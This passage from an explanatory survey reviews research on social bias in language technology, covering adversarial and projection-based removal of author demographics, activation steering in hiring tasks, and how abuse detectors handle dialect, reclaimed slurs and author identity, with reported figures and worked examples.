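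The evidence the two papers cite for the claim is also weaker than it looks. The 2023 paper cites methods that find the part of a model's word vectors associated with gender or religion and delete it. These methods remove information about groups, so their success gives little reason to add information about authors. The 2026 paper cites Garimella and colleagues' experiment as an example of reducing social bias, but that experiment used no individual histories, and training on women's blogs barely lowered the bias score.

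As of December 2026, no published study appears to have tested HaRT, GRIT or HU-Llama for stereotypes or for bias against writers by race, gender or dialect. A study of personalised chatbots, *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026), reports that user profiles and stored memories made 13 models more likely to agree excessively with users and to narrow the range of information they offered, but it did not test for social bias.

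The closest later work is *POLAR* (Bento, Buzelin and colleagues, 2026), an association test for individual authors. It gives each author their own code word and trains BERT on the author's posts with the code word in front, so that the code word's vector comes to summarise the author's language. Much like SEAT, it then measures how much closer this vector lies to one list of words or phrases than to another. On a white supremacist forum, authors' vectors were strongly associated with slurs.

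The test measures prejudice in an author's language, not whether a model treats that author unfairly. But the result suggests another risk of using author history. To predict a hostile person's next words well from their earlier ones, a model has to reproduce their hostility. As it becomes more accurate about its users, it could therefore become more biased about the people they describe.

Researchers could test directly for bias against writers using the star ratings that Soni and colleagues already have. They would attach the same review to histories of authors from different groups, matched for length, subject and past ratings. If the predicted rating still changed with the author's group, the model would be using the history to stereotype.

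## Training a model to ignore the author's group

Group labels and author history give a model more information about the writer. The opposite approach is to remove information about the author's group from the model's internal representation of a text, so that its predictions can't depend on that information. This approach uses group labels only during training.

### Adversarial removal step by step

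In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, Elazar and Goldberg (2018) used a network with three parts. An encoder turns a text into a vector. A classifier predicts the task label from the vector, such as whether a tweet is happy or sad. A second classifier, the adversary, predicts the author's group from the same vector. Training repeats four steps.

1. The encoder turns a batch of texts into vectors.
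2. The classifier predicts each text's label, and the adversary predicts its author's group.
3. The training program adjusts the classifier and the adversary to reduce their own errors.
4. It adjusts the encoder to reduce the classifier's error and increase the adversary's.

The last step uses gradient reversal. A gradient shows how a small change to each parameter would affect an error, and the program flips the sign of the adversary's gradient before it reaches the encoder. With $L_y$ as the classifier's error, $L_z$ as the adversary's, and $\lambda$ as the strength of the reversal, the encoder and classifier minimise

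$$L_y-\lambda L_z$$

while the adversary minimises $L_z$. Suppose that raising one encoder parameter would reduce the classifier's error at a rate of 0.3 and the adversary's at a rate of 0.2. With $\lambda=1$, the net benefit is 0.3 − 0.2, or 0.1, so the program raises the parameter. With $\lambda=2$, the net benefit is −0.1, so the program lowers it, giving up some accuracy on the task to hide the group.

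### Weighting the words

Liu and colleagues used gradient reversal against a bias they had deliberately created. Their training data had equal numbers of positive and negative examples and equal numbers from each group, but the ratio of positive to negative was 4 to 1 in one group and 1 to 4 in the other. A small neural network trained on this data made very different errors for the two groups.

| Task | Authors | False positives (%) | False negatives (%) |
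|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | White | 46.97 | 21.29 |
| Sentiment | Black | 23.38 | 62.75 |
| Hate speech | White | 80.33 | 12.13 |
| Hate speech | Non-white | 1.77 | 49.35 |

If "positive" means hateful in the second task, as it usually does, the network wrongly flagged four out of five harmless tweets by white authors and almost none by other authors. White authors fared worse only because the researchers had made most of the training examples by white authors positive.

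To find out how the bias arose, Liu and colleagues compared the words the network relied on for the task with the words a second network relied on to identify the author's group. As they made the data more skewed, the two sets overlapped more and the difference in outcomes grew. This supports their explanation that the network had learned to use the author's style as a shortcut.

Debiased-TC adds a layer that weights every word before the text reaches the classifier. The adversary receives the same weighted words. Gradient reversal trains the layer to give more weight to words that help with the task and less to words that reveal the author's group. In "Yup, I goin to be a great guest", most of the weight should fall on "great" and very little on "yup" or "goin".

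The table shows the overall accuracy and the differences in error rates between the groups, in percentage points. The "mention" task is to detect whether a tweet originally addressed another user.

| Task and group | False positives, before | After | False negatives, before | After | Accuracy, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, race | 23.6 | 6.1 | 41.5 | 4.6 | 61.4 | 63.6 |
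| Mention, race | 32.7 | 3.6 | 17.6 | 2.4 | 70.8 | 73.2 |
| Mention, gender | 11.6 | 4.0 | 10.0 | 3.0 | 81.9 | 81.7 |
| Mention, age | 15.0 | 7.3 | 10.0 | 2.9 | 80.6 | 80.4 |
| Hate speech, race | 78.6 | 76.0 | 37.2 | 17.1 | 64.1 | 69.1 |

The method worked well in the first four rows, with little or no loss of accuracy. On hate speech, it more than halved the difference in false negatives but left a difference of 76 points in false positives. The paper doesn't explain this failure.

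One of the paper's measures also makes the sentiment result look more complete than it is. Demographic parity difference fell from 32.5 points to 0.7, so the network labelled nearly the same share of each group's tweets as happy. But the groups still differed by 6.1 and 4.6 points in the two error rates. With gaps that large, the shares could be this close only if the same group had more errors of both kinds, so the network was still about 5 points less accurate for that group.

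Liu and colleagues report that weighting the training examples didn't help, but Han and colleagues found that it did. On the sentiment task, one of Liu's two networks has identical results with and without weighting, to two decimal places. Correct weights would have made some tweets count four times as much as others, so the weights probably never took effect in that run.

### What a fresh classifier could recover

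Liu and colleagues measured predictions but did not check whether the author's group could still be recovered from inside the network. Elazar and Goldberg had run such a check in 2018. After adversarial training, they froze the encoder and trained a new classifier to predict the author's group from its vectors. The group had "leaked" if the new classifier did better than chance, which was 50 percent because each group supplied half of the tweets.

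| Task and group | Group recovered, no removal (%) | After removal (%) | Task accuracy, no removal (%) | After removal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, race | 64.5 | 56.0 | 67.4 | 64.7 |
| Mention, race | 71.5 | 63.1 | 81.2 | 81.5 |
| Mention, gender | 60.1 | 58.5 | 77.5 | 75.6 |
| Mention, age | 59.4 | 57.3 | 74.7 | 72.5 |

The encoder's output can still hold information about the author's group when the adversary's accuracy is about 50 percent, the level expected after complete removal. The adversary's accuracy had fallen to about that level in all four cases. On sentiment it was 49.0 percent, but the fresh classifier reached 56.0 percent with the same design and data, and 59.7 percent on new tweets. A likely reason is that the encoder is trained against one particular adversary, which has to keep adapting as the encoder changes. A fresh classifier can be trained for longer on an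 encoder that no longer changes.

Elazar and Goldberg examined the tweets for which the fresh classifiers most consistently identified the author's group, such as "Naw im cool". These tweets contained rarer words than the others. The researchers suggest that these words appeared too rarely in training for the encoder to learn to hide the group they indicate.

Using five adversaries at once reduced recovery of the author's group on the sentiment task to 54.8 percent, but with ten, the network could no longer learn the task. Removal was harder when the training data was skewed. Recovery was then 73.5 percent without removal, 60.6 percent with one adversary and 58.6 percent with five. Using five adversaries also lowered task accuracy from 79.5 to 71.5 percent.

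### Removal by repeated projection

Adversarial training is unstable and requires retraining the encoder. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, proposed a method that works on the vectors of a finished encoder. They first train a linear classifier, which predicts the group from a weighted sum of the numbers in the vector. The weights form a vector $w$ that points in the direction most useful for telling the groups apart. Projection removes the part of each text's vector $x$ that lies in that direction:

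$$x'=x-\frac{w\cdot x}{w\cdot w}\,w$$

If $w=(0.6,\,0.8)$ and $x=(2,\,1)$, then $w\cdot x$ is 2 and $w\cdot w$ is 1, so $x'$ is (0.8, −0.6). The weighted sum for $x'$ is 0.48 − 0.48 = 0. It is also zero for every other text after projection, so the classifier can no longer tell the groups apart. But the group may still be predictable from other directions, so the researchers train a new linear classifier on the projected vectors, remove its direction, and repeat until no linear classifier does better than guessing.

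Ravfogel and colleagues tested the method on tweets in African American English and Standard American English. With balanced data, it reduced the gap in true positive rates from 19 to 16 points and accuracy from 76 to 75 percent. When 80 percent of the happy tweets were in one dialect and 80 percent of the sad ones in the other, the gap fell from 45 to 15 points, but accuracy fell from 84 to 67 percent.

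Part of this 17-point loss came from removing a shortcut, which was to guess the mood from the dialect. Without projection, accuracy rose as the data became more skewed, which suggests that the test tweets had the same skew and that the shortcut improved accuracy on them. Compared with a classifier trained on balanced data, which scored 76 percent, about half of the loss came from losing the shortcut and half from losing useful information about mood. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, accuracy on sentiment rose after removal, probably because their test data had no skew and the shortcut only caused errors. The measured effect of removal on accuracy therefore depends heavily on the test data.

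Repeated projection protects only against linear classifiers. In a separate experiment on word vectors, Ravfogel and colleagues removed 35 directions associated with gender. A linear classifier's accuracy at separating male-associated from female-associated words fell from 100 to 49.3 percent, but a small neural network still reached 85.0 percent. Repeated projection may also use more rounds than necessary. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) found that one well-chosen projection gave comparable protection against linear classifiers and disturbed the remaining information less.

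### Leakage and unfair prediction

Leakage is about what a vector contains and unfair prediction is about how the classifier uses the vector, so either can occur without the other. Suppose one number in the vector indicates dialect and another indicates mood. If the classifier gives the dialect number a weight of zero, dialect has no effect on its predictions, but anyone with access to the vector could still read the author's dialect, which may threaten the author's privacy.

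A model with no leakage can also have different error rates across groups. Suppose that 80 of 100 messages from group A are happy, compared with 20 of 100 from group B. If the vectors contain no information about the group, the model will label the same share of each group's messages as happy, say 50 percent, which satisfies demographic parity. At best, it will correctly label 50 of group A's 80 happy messages, or 62.5 percent, and all 20 of group B's, while also labelling 30 of group B's sad messages as happy. The true positive rates then differ by 37.5 percentage points. Elazar and Goldberg prove that removing all information about the group would equalise both outcomes and error rates in their setup, but their proof relies on balanced data.

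*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves a related result for linear classifiers. When the group correlates with the task label, removing information about the group cannot hide the group both across all examples and among examples with the same label without also destroying the linear information about the task.

Suppose that, in the same two groups, group B's happy messages score 1 on average and its sad ones 0, for an overall average of 0.2. A larger share of group A's messages are happy, so removal has to shift its happy messages to 0.4 and its sad ones to −0.6 to match that overall average while keeping them one point apart. A happy message's score now indicates its author's group. A's happy messages are also closer to B's sad ones, so the classifier will confuse them more easily.

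He and colleagues tested image vectors, but the proof also applies to text vectors. They recommend removing only the differences between groups among examples with the same label. Ravfogel and colleagues had used a similar refinement, training each linear classifier on examples from a single class. This refinement preserves more of the task information, but the label still gives a clue to the group.

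*Impossibility results for fair representations* (2021) proves that no representation can guarantee demographic parity for every classifier that uses it in every population. A developer who removes group information using posts from one website would therefore have to check the result again on posts from another.

### Prototype texts instead of author labels

Iskander, Radinsky and Belinkov (2024), in *Leveraging Prototypical Representations for Mitigating Social Bias without Demographic Information*, try to avoid labelling authors at all. Their method, DAFair, uses pairs of short descriptions, such as "This biography is about a man" and "This biography is about a woman". ChatGPT wrote ten pairs for each task. During training, the program measures how similar each text's vector is to the two descriptions in a pair and converts the similarities $s_A$ and $s_B$ into shares:

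$$d_A=\frac{e^{s_A}}{e^{s_A}+e^{s_B}},\qquad d_B=1-d_A$$

It then adds a penalty to the usual error. The penalty is zero when both shares are 50 percent and grows as they move apart. For example, similarities of 2 and 1 give shares of 73 and 27 percent and a penalty of 0.11, while similarities of 3 and 1 give shares of 88 and 12 percent and a penalty of 0.33. Training therefore pushes each text towards the midpoint between the two descriptions.

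With BERT, the gap in true positive rates between men and women fell from 14.7 to 12.3 points when predicting occupations from biographies, and accuracy fell from 83.4 to 82.3 percent. When classifying the sentiment of tweets, the gap between dialects fell from 25.3 to 21.7 points, and accuracy fell from 79.2 to 77.2 percent. Both gaps shrank by about 15 percent, a modest reduction but larger than two other methods that need no labels achieved.

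DAFair also outperformed label-based removal when labels were scarce, with up to 100 labelled examples for tweets and 1,000 for biographies. The label-based methods did better with 1,000 labels for tweets and 100,000 for biographies. Iskander and colleagues still recommend collecting a small labelled set to check the results, so DAFair reduces the need for sensitive data but doesn't eliminate it. It also depends on how the model represents text about men and women, which may itself be stereotyped.

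### Tests on newer models

Most of these experiments used networks that are now obsolete. Two papers from 2026 also tested removal on vectors from newer models, and tried to prevent any classifier, linear or not, from recovering the removed information. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) found that after the best earlier methods were applied to BERT's vectors, race or gender could still be recovered at 8 to 14 points above chance. The paper's own method, Obliviator, brought recovery close to chance by minimising a statistical measure of dependence that also detects non-linear relationships. It also made sentiment predictions differ less between dialects, but it reduced accuracy more when the training data was more skewed.

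Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) reduced this drawback in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*. They trained one network to compress a vector and another to reconstruct the original from the compressed version and the group label. The compressed version must also be statistically independent of the label. Because the second network gets the group information from the label, the first can leave that information out and keep everything else.

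On BERT's vectors for biographies, this method reduced the accuracy of predicting gender to about 56 percent, roughly chance for that dataset, while professions could still be predicted with 74 percent accuracy. At the same level of gender removal, the two versions of Obliviator scored about 56 and 61 percent on professions. On vectors from DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter model, this method scored about 76 percent on professions and about 57 percent on gender. Better removal is therefore possible, but Simai and colleagues warn that it is "not a fairness guarantee".

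Other researchers have changed a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a text, as it makes decisions. Nguyen and Tan (2025), in *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, gave small chat models fictional applications in which only the name indicated race. They located the part of the activations that carried information about race. Replacing that part with an average over all races reduced the bias of Gemma 2B, a Google model, by 37 to 57 percent. But the method could fail when the format of the prompt changed.

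Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, got more reliable results with models of 12 to 27 billion parameters. They asked the models to screen real CVs, with instructions not to discriminate. In simple tests the instructions worked, but adding details about the employer produced gaps in interview rates of up to 11 points in favour of Black candidates. The researchers then found a direction $u$ that separates the average activations for two groups, and moved each activation $v$ to the midpoint $b$ along it:

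$$v'=v-(u\cdot v-b)\,u$$

The gaps fell below 2.5 points in every test. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points. The correction also worked when the only clue to race was membership in a historically Black college's alumni network, even though the researchers had derived the direction from other examples.

Neither study varied the applicant's writing style, and Törnberg's results suggest that a correction for names may not work for dialect. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) raises the same concern about safety training.

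### Proxies and the loss of dialect

Deleting explicit signs of a group often leaves proxies, other words or details that correlate with it. In *Don't Just Clean It, Proxy Clean It*, Panda, Kobren and colleagues (2022) studied this for bias about the people a text describes rather than its author. When fine-tuning BERT, they masked identity terms and the words that occur unusually often near them. In classifying occupations from biographies, the gap between men and women was 14.5 points without masking, 10.3 with only pronouns masked, and 8.8 with proxies masked too. Accuracy was 86.0, 85.9 and 84.4 percent, respectively. In detecting toxic comments, masking identity terms alone did not reduce false alarms about comments containing "gay" or "homosexual", but masking proxies too reduced them by more than 60 percent.

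Proxies for a writer's group are harder to mask, because they include spelling, grammar and choice of subject. Some also help a model interpret phrases that groups use differently. Removing them could, for example, lead an abuse detector to misread words that are insults in one community and friendly in another.

In the tweets that most of these papers use, "race" is estimated from the author's location and words, so a Black author who writes in Standard American English may be labelled white. Removing "race" from a model trained on these labels mostly removes information about dialect. Success on this data doesn't show that the model treats Black and white authors alike when they write in the same dialect.

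A model needs information about the writer's dialect when it replies to a text or continues it. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) tested six models with 14 to 70 billion parameters and found that they preferred continuations in Standard American English even after text in African American English. Grammatical features such as the double negative in "ain't nobody" triggered this preference most strongly. The researchers reduced the bias by shifting the models' activations along a dialect direction, which improved the match with the writer's dialect about twice as much as the best alternative. Deleting that direction would have removed the information the models needed to answer people in their own dialect.

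## Telling an abuse detector who is speaking

An abuse detector is a classifier that flags hateful, threatening or insulting posts so that a website can hide or review them. Whether a post is abusive can depend on who wrote it, unlike whether it is happy or sad. For example, many LGBTQ+ people call themselves "queer", a word that outsiders long used as an insult. Linguists call this reclamation. A detector that has no information about the author can easily misjudge such words, either flagging a harmless author's post or missing real abuse.

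### The same remark from two speakers

*COBRA Frames* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) discusses the remark "your English is very good". It is a compliment when an English teacher says it to a student, but a white man who says it to a non-white colleague may be implying that non-white people are not native speakers.

Suppose a detector receives this remark 200 times, 100 times from teachers and 100 times from colleagues. The remark is an insult in 5 of the teachers' cases and 70 of the colleagues'. A detector that is given only the words must treat all 200 alike. If it flags none, it misses 75 insults, and if it flags all of them, it raises 125 false alarms. A detector that is also given the speaker's role can flag only the colleagues. It then misses 5 insults and raises 30 false alarms, a total of 35 mistakes instead of at least 75. But the 30 colleagues it wrongly flags used the same words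 as the teachers, and it flags them only because colleagues in general more often use the remark as an insult.

More detail about the situation could clear some of those colleagues. To test whether a model can use such detail, Zhou et al. collected about 1,000 remarks that people had reported as subtle insults. For nearly all of them, they had GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, write one harmless context and one offensive context, each with a speaker, a listener and a situation. They then tested their own models on 344 cases where three human annotators agreed. A model trained without contexts was 29 percent less accurate than one trained with them.

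Some loss was inevitable, because a model without the context must give the same answer to both versions of a remark. The test shows that a model can learn to use context, but not how often real posts depend on it. The test also varied the speaker, listener and setting together. The setting mattered, since 28 percent of the more offensive contexts were workplaces, compared with 6 percent of the less offensive ones.

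### Annotators who knew the writer's dialect or race

In African American English, "his ass" can mean "him". But in 2018, Perspective, a toxicity detector from Google's sister company Jigsaw, gave "I saw his ass yesterday" a toxicity score of 95 percent and "I saw him yesterday" 6 percent. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) gives this example and traces the bias against writers of the dialect to the labels in the training data.

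The researchers examined two widely used collections of tweets that paid annotators had labelled. They used a separate model to estimate the probability that each tweet was in African American English, then correlated this probability with the labels. A correlation of 0 would mean no linear relationship, and 1 a perfect one. They also trained a classifier on each collection and measured how often it wrongly gave the label to tweets in each dialect.

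| Collection | Tweets | Label | Correlation with African American English | False alarms, African American English (%) | False alarms, white-aligned English (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 24,783 | Offensive | 0.420 | 46.3 | 9.0 |
| 2018 | 99,996 | Abusive | 0.355 | 26.0 | 4.5 |

The more serious labels had weaker correlations, at −0.057 for "hate speech" in the first collection and 0.141 for "hateful" in the second. The second correlation fell to 0.047 when Sap and colleagues left out tweets containing the singular or plural of one reclaimed word.

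The classifiers also reproduced the bias on new tweets. The one trained on the 2017 collection gave tweets in African American English an average probability of 38.7 percent of being offensive, compared with 18.5 percent for white-aligned English. A second set contained 5.4 million tweets from users who had reported their race in a survey. The average probability was 20.0 percent for the 374 African American users and 13.5 percent for the 3,184 white users. The smaller difference is consistent with the classifier reacting to dialect, since many Black people don't use the dialect in every tweet.

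These correlations could in principle reflect a real difference in how offensive the tweets were. Sap and colleagues assumed that tweets in different dialects are equally toxic on average. Their experiment gives more direct evidence, because it kept the tweets the same and changed what annotators knew about who wrote them. They took 1,351 tweets from the two collections and obtained five ratings of each tweet in each of three conditions. A control group of 110 annotators saw only the tweet. Another 143 also saw its estimated dialect, and 81 saw the writer's likely race, which the researchers had inferred from the dialect. The table gives the percentage of "yes" answers for tweets in African American English.

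| Information given | Could offend anyone (%) | Offends the annotator (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.5 | 26.9 |
| Dialect | 33.1 | 23.2 |
| Likely race | 30.1 | 18.0 |

With "no" as 0, "maybe" as 0.5 and "yes" as 1, the average answer to the first question fell from 0.55 to 0.44 in both informed groups. On the second question it fell from 0.33 to 0.25 when annotators knew the likely race. These three differences were statistically significant, but the effect of dialect on the second question was not.

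Besides giving a fact about the author, the informed annotators' instructions said that certain words are usually less toxic when a minority uses them, and named two that are harmless in African American English. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of knowing about the author from the effect of this guidance. About three quarters of the annotators were white, and some may have wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced. The researchers also had no correct answer for each tweet, so annotators may have given some of the lower ratings to real insults.

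Choosing annotators by race may not solve the problem. *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021) found that annotators' race did not affect their ratings of posts in African American English. But according to *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, annotators who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate posts in the dialect as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic.

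Informing annotators has a practical advantage over the other methods in this section because the finished detector needs no information about new writers. Only the people who label the training data need author information. Sap and colleagues did not train a detector on the new ratings, so they did not measure how much of the bias would disappear.

### Language models and reclaimed slurs

Dorn, Morstatter and colleagues (2024) told the detector itself about the author. For *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias*, they collected tweets from people with non-binary pronouns in their profiles, including someone who wished for "another queer coworker". They turned the tweets into 109 templates and inserted eight different slurs into each. Six transgender or non-binary annotators rated the resulting posts, two to each post, once assuming the author belonged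 to the group the slur refers to and once assuming the author did not. Leaving aside uncertain cases, they judged 15.5 percent of the posts harmful if the author was a member of the group and 82.4 percent harmful if the author was not.

The definition of harm accounts for part of this difference. It listed nine acts, including attacking or stereotyping a minority, that counted as harmful only when an outsider did them. Only two acts, causing fear of injury and defending an oppressive system, counted as harmful no matter who did them.

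Three language models, all now outdated, then judged the posts under three prompts. The first prompt gave no author information. The second added a sentence such as "An ingroup member wrote the following post", and the third also gave four worked examples with explanations. The paper reports precision $P$, the share of flagged posts that were harmful, and recall $R$, the share of harmful posts that the model flagged. With $\pi$ as the share of all posts that were harmful, the false alarm rate is

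$$\text{FPR}=\frac{R\,\pi\,(1-P)}{P\,(1-\pi)}$$

On members' posts with the first prompt, GPT-3.5 had a precision of 0.18 and a recall of 0.97. With $\pi=0.155$, this gives a false alarm rate of about 81 percent. The first column of figures below comes from this formula and is approximate because the published scores are rounded.

| Model and prompt | False alarms, members (%) | Missed harm, members (%) | Missed harm, outsiders (%) |
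|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, no identity | 81 | 3 | 36 |
| With identity | 53 | 8 | 20 |
| With identity and examples | 37 | 10 | 47 |
| Llama 2, no identity | 70 | 10 | 46 |
| With identity | 77 | 8 | 20 |
| With identity and examples | 21 | 22 | 19 |
| Mistral, no identity | 38 | 35 | 68 |
| With identity | 17 | 58 | 80 |
| With identity and examples | 11 | 72 | 51 |

Stating the author's identity reduced false alarms on members' posts for two of the three models, and adding examples reduced them for all three. But the models also missed more harm in members' posts, especially Mistral, which ended up missing 72 percent of it. In outsiders' posts, Llama 2 missed much less harm when given identity and examples, while GPT-3.5 missed more.

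Understanding contributed little to the models' apparent success with outsiders' posts. Of the posts they flagged, between 79 and 87 percent were harmful, compared with the 82 percent expected from flagging posts at random. Flagging every post would give an F1 score of 0.90, higher than any of the models achieved. The identity sentence seems mainly to have changed how many posts the models flagged. There is better evidence that the models interpreted members' posts. When Llama 2 was given examples, 40 percent of the members' posts it flagged were harmful, compared with the 15.5 percent expected by chance.

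Some posts made the author's membership clear, for instance by saying "some of us". Dorn and colleagues report that the models did worst on these, with F1 scores of at most 0.24. But the recall figures suggest that only about 15 of these 464 posts were harmful, and F1 tends to be low when the class is so rare. The posts were also unusually difficult because the researchers had chosen tweets that an existing detector rated as highly toxic.

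### Author biographies in the 2026 shared task

*MultiPRIDE at EVALITA 2026*, by Ferrando, Draetta and colleagues (2026), describes a larger and more recent test. Nineteen teams built systems to decide whether social media posts used LGBTQ+ terms in a reclaimed way. For Italian and Spanish, teams could enter one system that used only the post and another that also used the author's profile biography. The organisers had expected biographies to help because reclamation depends heavily on who is writing.

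Adding biographies mostly didn't help. In 24 comparisons between runs with and without them, including the organisers' own baselines, the F1 score rose in 9 and fell in 15. The largest gain was 3.4 points and the largest loss was 15.5. The share of reclaimed posts that the system recognised, which matters most for false accusations, rose in 10 comparisons, fell in 13 and stayed the same in one. Teams may have changed other parts of their systems between runs, so biographies may not explain every difference.

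The best Italian system with biographies recognised 117 of 139 reclaimed posts, compared with 106 without biographies. It also wrongly labelled 22 of the 586 other posts as reclaimed, up from 17. The five extra mistakes may not be missed abuse, because the "not reclaimed" class includes neutral uses of words such as "trans". The task therefore gives better evidence about false accusations than about missed abuse.

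Two teams blamed the biographies, which were often irrelevant, such as "Music lover" or "Madrid". Biographies also had little to add to the Italian posts, because a system could often classify a post correctly from one word alone. Three forms of one word appeared 61 times in reclaimed posts and never in others, while "trans" appeared 5 times in reclaimed posts and 451 times in others.

In *AIWizards at MULTIPRIDE*, Tedeschini and Fasulo (2026) assumed that LGBTQ+ people are more likely to reclaim slurs, and trained a model to estimate from posts and biographies whether an author belonged to the community. Their best F1 scores were 0.856 for Italian and 0.695 for Spanish. The organisers' baseline, which simply joined the biography to the post, scored 0.898 and 0.697. Inferring this sensitive attribute therefore brought no advantage over the simpler method.

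### A separate detector for African American English

A detector can also use dialect to take account of the writer without asking for their identity. In *Mitigating Racial Biases in Toxic Language Detection with an Equity-Based Ensemble Framework*, Halevy, Harris and colleagues (2021) combined three models.

1. A general detector, based on BERT, classifies the tweet. If it finds the tweet harmless, that decision stands.
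2. If it flags the tweet, a second model estimates the dialect. The flag stands unless the probability of African American English is at least 60 percent.
3. A specialised detector makes the final decision on the remaining tweets. The researchers had trained it further on tweets by African American authors, then on labelled tweets in the dialect.

The specialised detector can remove an abuse label but cannot add one. Compared with the same general detector alone, the system can therefore only reduce false alarms and increase missed abuse for tweets in African American English. The table compares the system with a BERT detector on four sets of tweets. The last two sets combine several collections, and "hate" uses a narrower definition than "toxic".

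| Data | False alarms, BERT (%) | Combined system | Missed abuse, BERT (%) | Combined system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 collection | 30.8 | 26.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 2018 collection | 22.9 | 18.3 | 0.1 | 1.6 |
| Toxic | 30.0 | 27.7 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| Hate | 3.5 | 0.8 | 52.4 | 79.5 |

On the first three sets, false alarms fell by 2 to 5 points. The rate on the "toxic" set was still about five times as high for African American English as for Standard American English (27.7 against 5.2 percent). On the "hate" set, missed abuse rose sharply as false alarms fell.

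Annotators had labelled 98 percent of the tweets in African American English in the 2017 collection as toxic, which left only about 13 harmless ones in the test data. The 2018 collection had about 17. The improvement on each collection therefore amounts to less than one tweet per run. By comparison, *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2020) used adversarial removal to reduce false alarms on this dialect by 2.2 to 3.2 percent.

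Some of the "missed abuse" was not abuse. Halevy and colleagues read the 17 tweets in the dialect that their system got wrong in one run, and judged that the original annotators had mislabelled six of them. Three others were toxic tweets that the general detector had flagged, but the dialect model wrongly identified them as African American English and the specialised detector let them through. Two of these were abuse aimed at Black people, and one of the two used a crude imitation of dialect spelling, so a system that flags a dialect less readily can also miss abuse that mocks it.

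### Judging the person instead of the post

A detector can also use the author's other posts and contacts, which websites already have. The evidence that this helps is mixed. *The Effects of User Features on Twitter Hate Speech Detection* reports slight improvements from such information in three languages, but no correlation between users' characteristics and hateful text.

In *Understanding and Interpreting the Impact of User Context in Hate Speech Detection*, Mosca, Wich and Groh (2021) examined how a detector uses information about a tweet's author. One network received only the words of the tweet. Another also received the author's vocabulary across all their tweets in the dataset, and a list of the accounts that followed the author or that the author followed. On a collection of racist, sexist and other tweets, the extra information raised the overall F1 score from 0.829 to 0.872, and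 the score for sexist tweets from 0.703 to 0.832.

The researchers then wrote a tweet calling Muslims "the worst" and ran it through the second network three times, changing only the author. The estimated probability of racism was 64 percent when the author had posted other racist tweets, 19 percent when the author had posted no hateful tweets, and 12 percent when the author had posted sexist tweets. The words contributed about the same each time, so the author's record accounted for the differences. The network without author information gave the same tweet a 75 percent probability of racism.

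Unlike a reclaimed word, whose meaning depends on who uses it, the tweet is hostile to Muslims whoever posts it. By the earlier test of changing the author and keeping the text fixed, the network used its author information badly, because it missed the abuse when the author had a clean record. A bad record could presumably also make a harmless post look abusive, though Mosca and colleagues did not test that.

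The training data made this outcome likely. According to Sap and colleagues, one user wrote 99 percent of the racist tweets in this collection and two users wrote 70 percent of the sexist ones. Recognising those accounts is almost enough to get the labels right, so much of the gain in accuracy may disappear with new users. Author information did help with a similar tweet about Black people, which the network with that information rated 55 percent likely to be racist, compared with only 24 percent for the network without it.

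### False claims, abuse between members and privacy

People can lie about who they are. If a claim of membership made a detector more lenient, abusers would have a reason to make one. Dorn and colleagues' ratings give a rough idea of how many false claims such a system could tolerate. If a share $f$ of the people claiming membership are outsiders, the proportion of harmful posts among them is

$$0.155(1-f)+0.824f$$

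If one claim in ten were false, 22 percent of these posts would be harmful. More than half would be harmful only if more than about 52 percent of the claims were false. These figures assume that liars post the same mixture as other outsiders. If everything liars posted were harmful, that threshold would fall to about 41 percent. A claim can therefore be useful evidence even when some people lie, but it is a poor reason to exempt an account from moderation.

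Members of a group also abuse one another. Even under Dorn and colleagues' narrow definition, the annotators found some members' posts harmful, mostly when the author used the slur for somebody else. They never found a member's post harmful when the author was recalling hearing a slur. This suggests that a detector should use the author's identity only to interpret the ambiguous word, and should still flag threats and targeted insults from anyone. The Mistral results show how easily a model can become too lenient.

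Friendly use may also affect other people. In *Reclaimed hate speech backfires by desensitizing listeners, study finds*, Petrova (2026) reports experiments in which reclaimed homophobic language made some heterosexual listeners less sensitive to ordinary hate speech and worsened the mood of gay listeners. A website could reasonably respond with a content warning or a filter that readers control, since the poster has not attacked anyone.

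The objection about privacy is harder to answer. To consider the author's identity when judging every post, a platform would need to know or infer its users' race, gender identity or sexual orientation, and the law often restricts using such data. A leak could expose people who are not open about their identity. Inferring dialect instead doesn't avoid the problem, because, as *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (2022) points out, dialect can be a proxy for race. Zhou and colleagues declined on ethical grounds to infer the demographics of authors or readers.

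Self-disclosure would involve less data. An author could attach a note to one post, or rely on what the post already says, without the platform recording a permanent label. The platform could also wait to seek context until a detector flags an ambiguous word. A human reviewer could then read the conversation before the platform removes the post, and the author could appeal and explain. The platform could delete the explanation after settling the case.

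An appeal still puts the burden on the people whose posts the detector most often wrongly flags. They have to notice the decision, wait for a review and perhaps tell a stranger about their sexuality, and many will give up. Reviewers may also disagree about what counts as reclaimed. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, the MultiPRIDE annotators scored 0.60 for Italian, 0.30 for Spanish and 0.16 for English. Authors' appeals also don't address missed abuse, so its targets need a way to report posts that the detector has allowed.

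## Chatbots that react to signs of who the user is

Developers can choose whether to give an abuse detector a label or biography describing the author, but a chatbot gets information about its users whether or not anyone intends it to. People write to it in their own dialect, make mistakes typical of English learners, give a first name or mention their age, and some chatbots store such details for later conversations. Two people who ask for the same thing may then get different replies. Developers can correct what a chatbot infers about a user, use it or try to suppress it.

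### Prejudice against dialects

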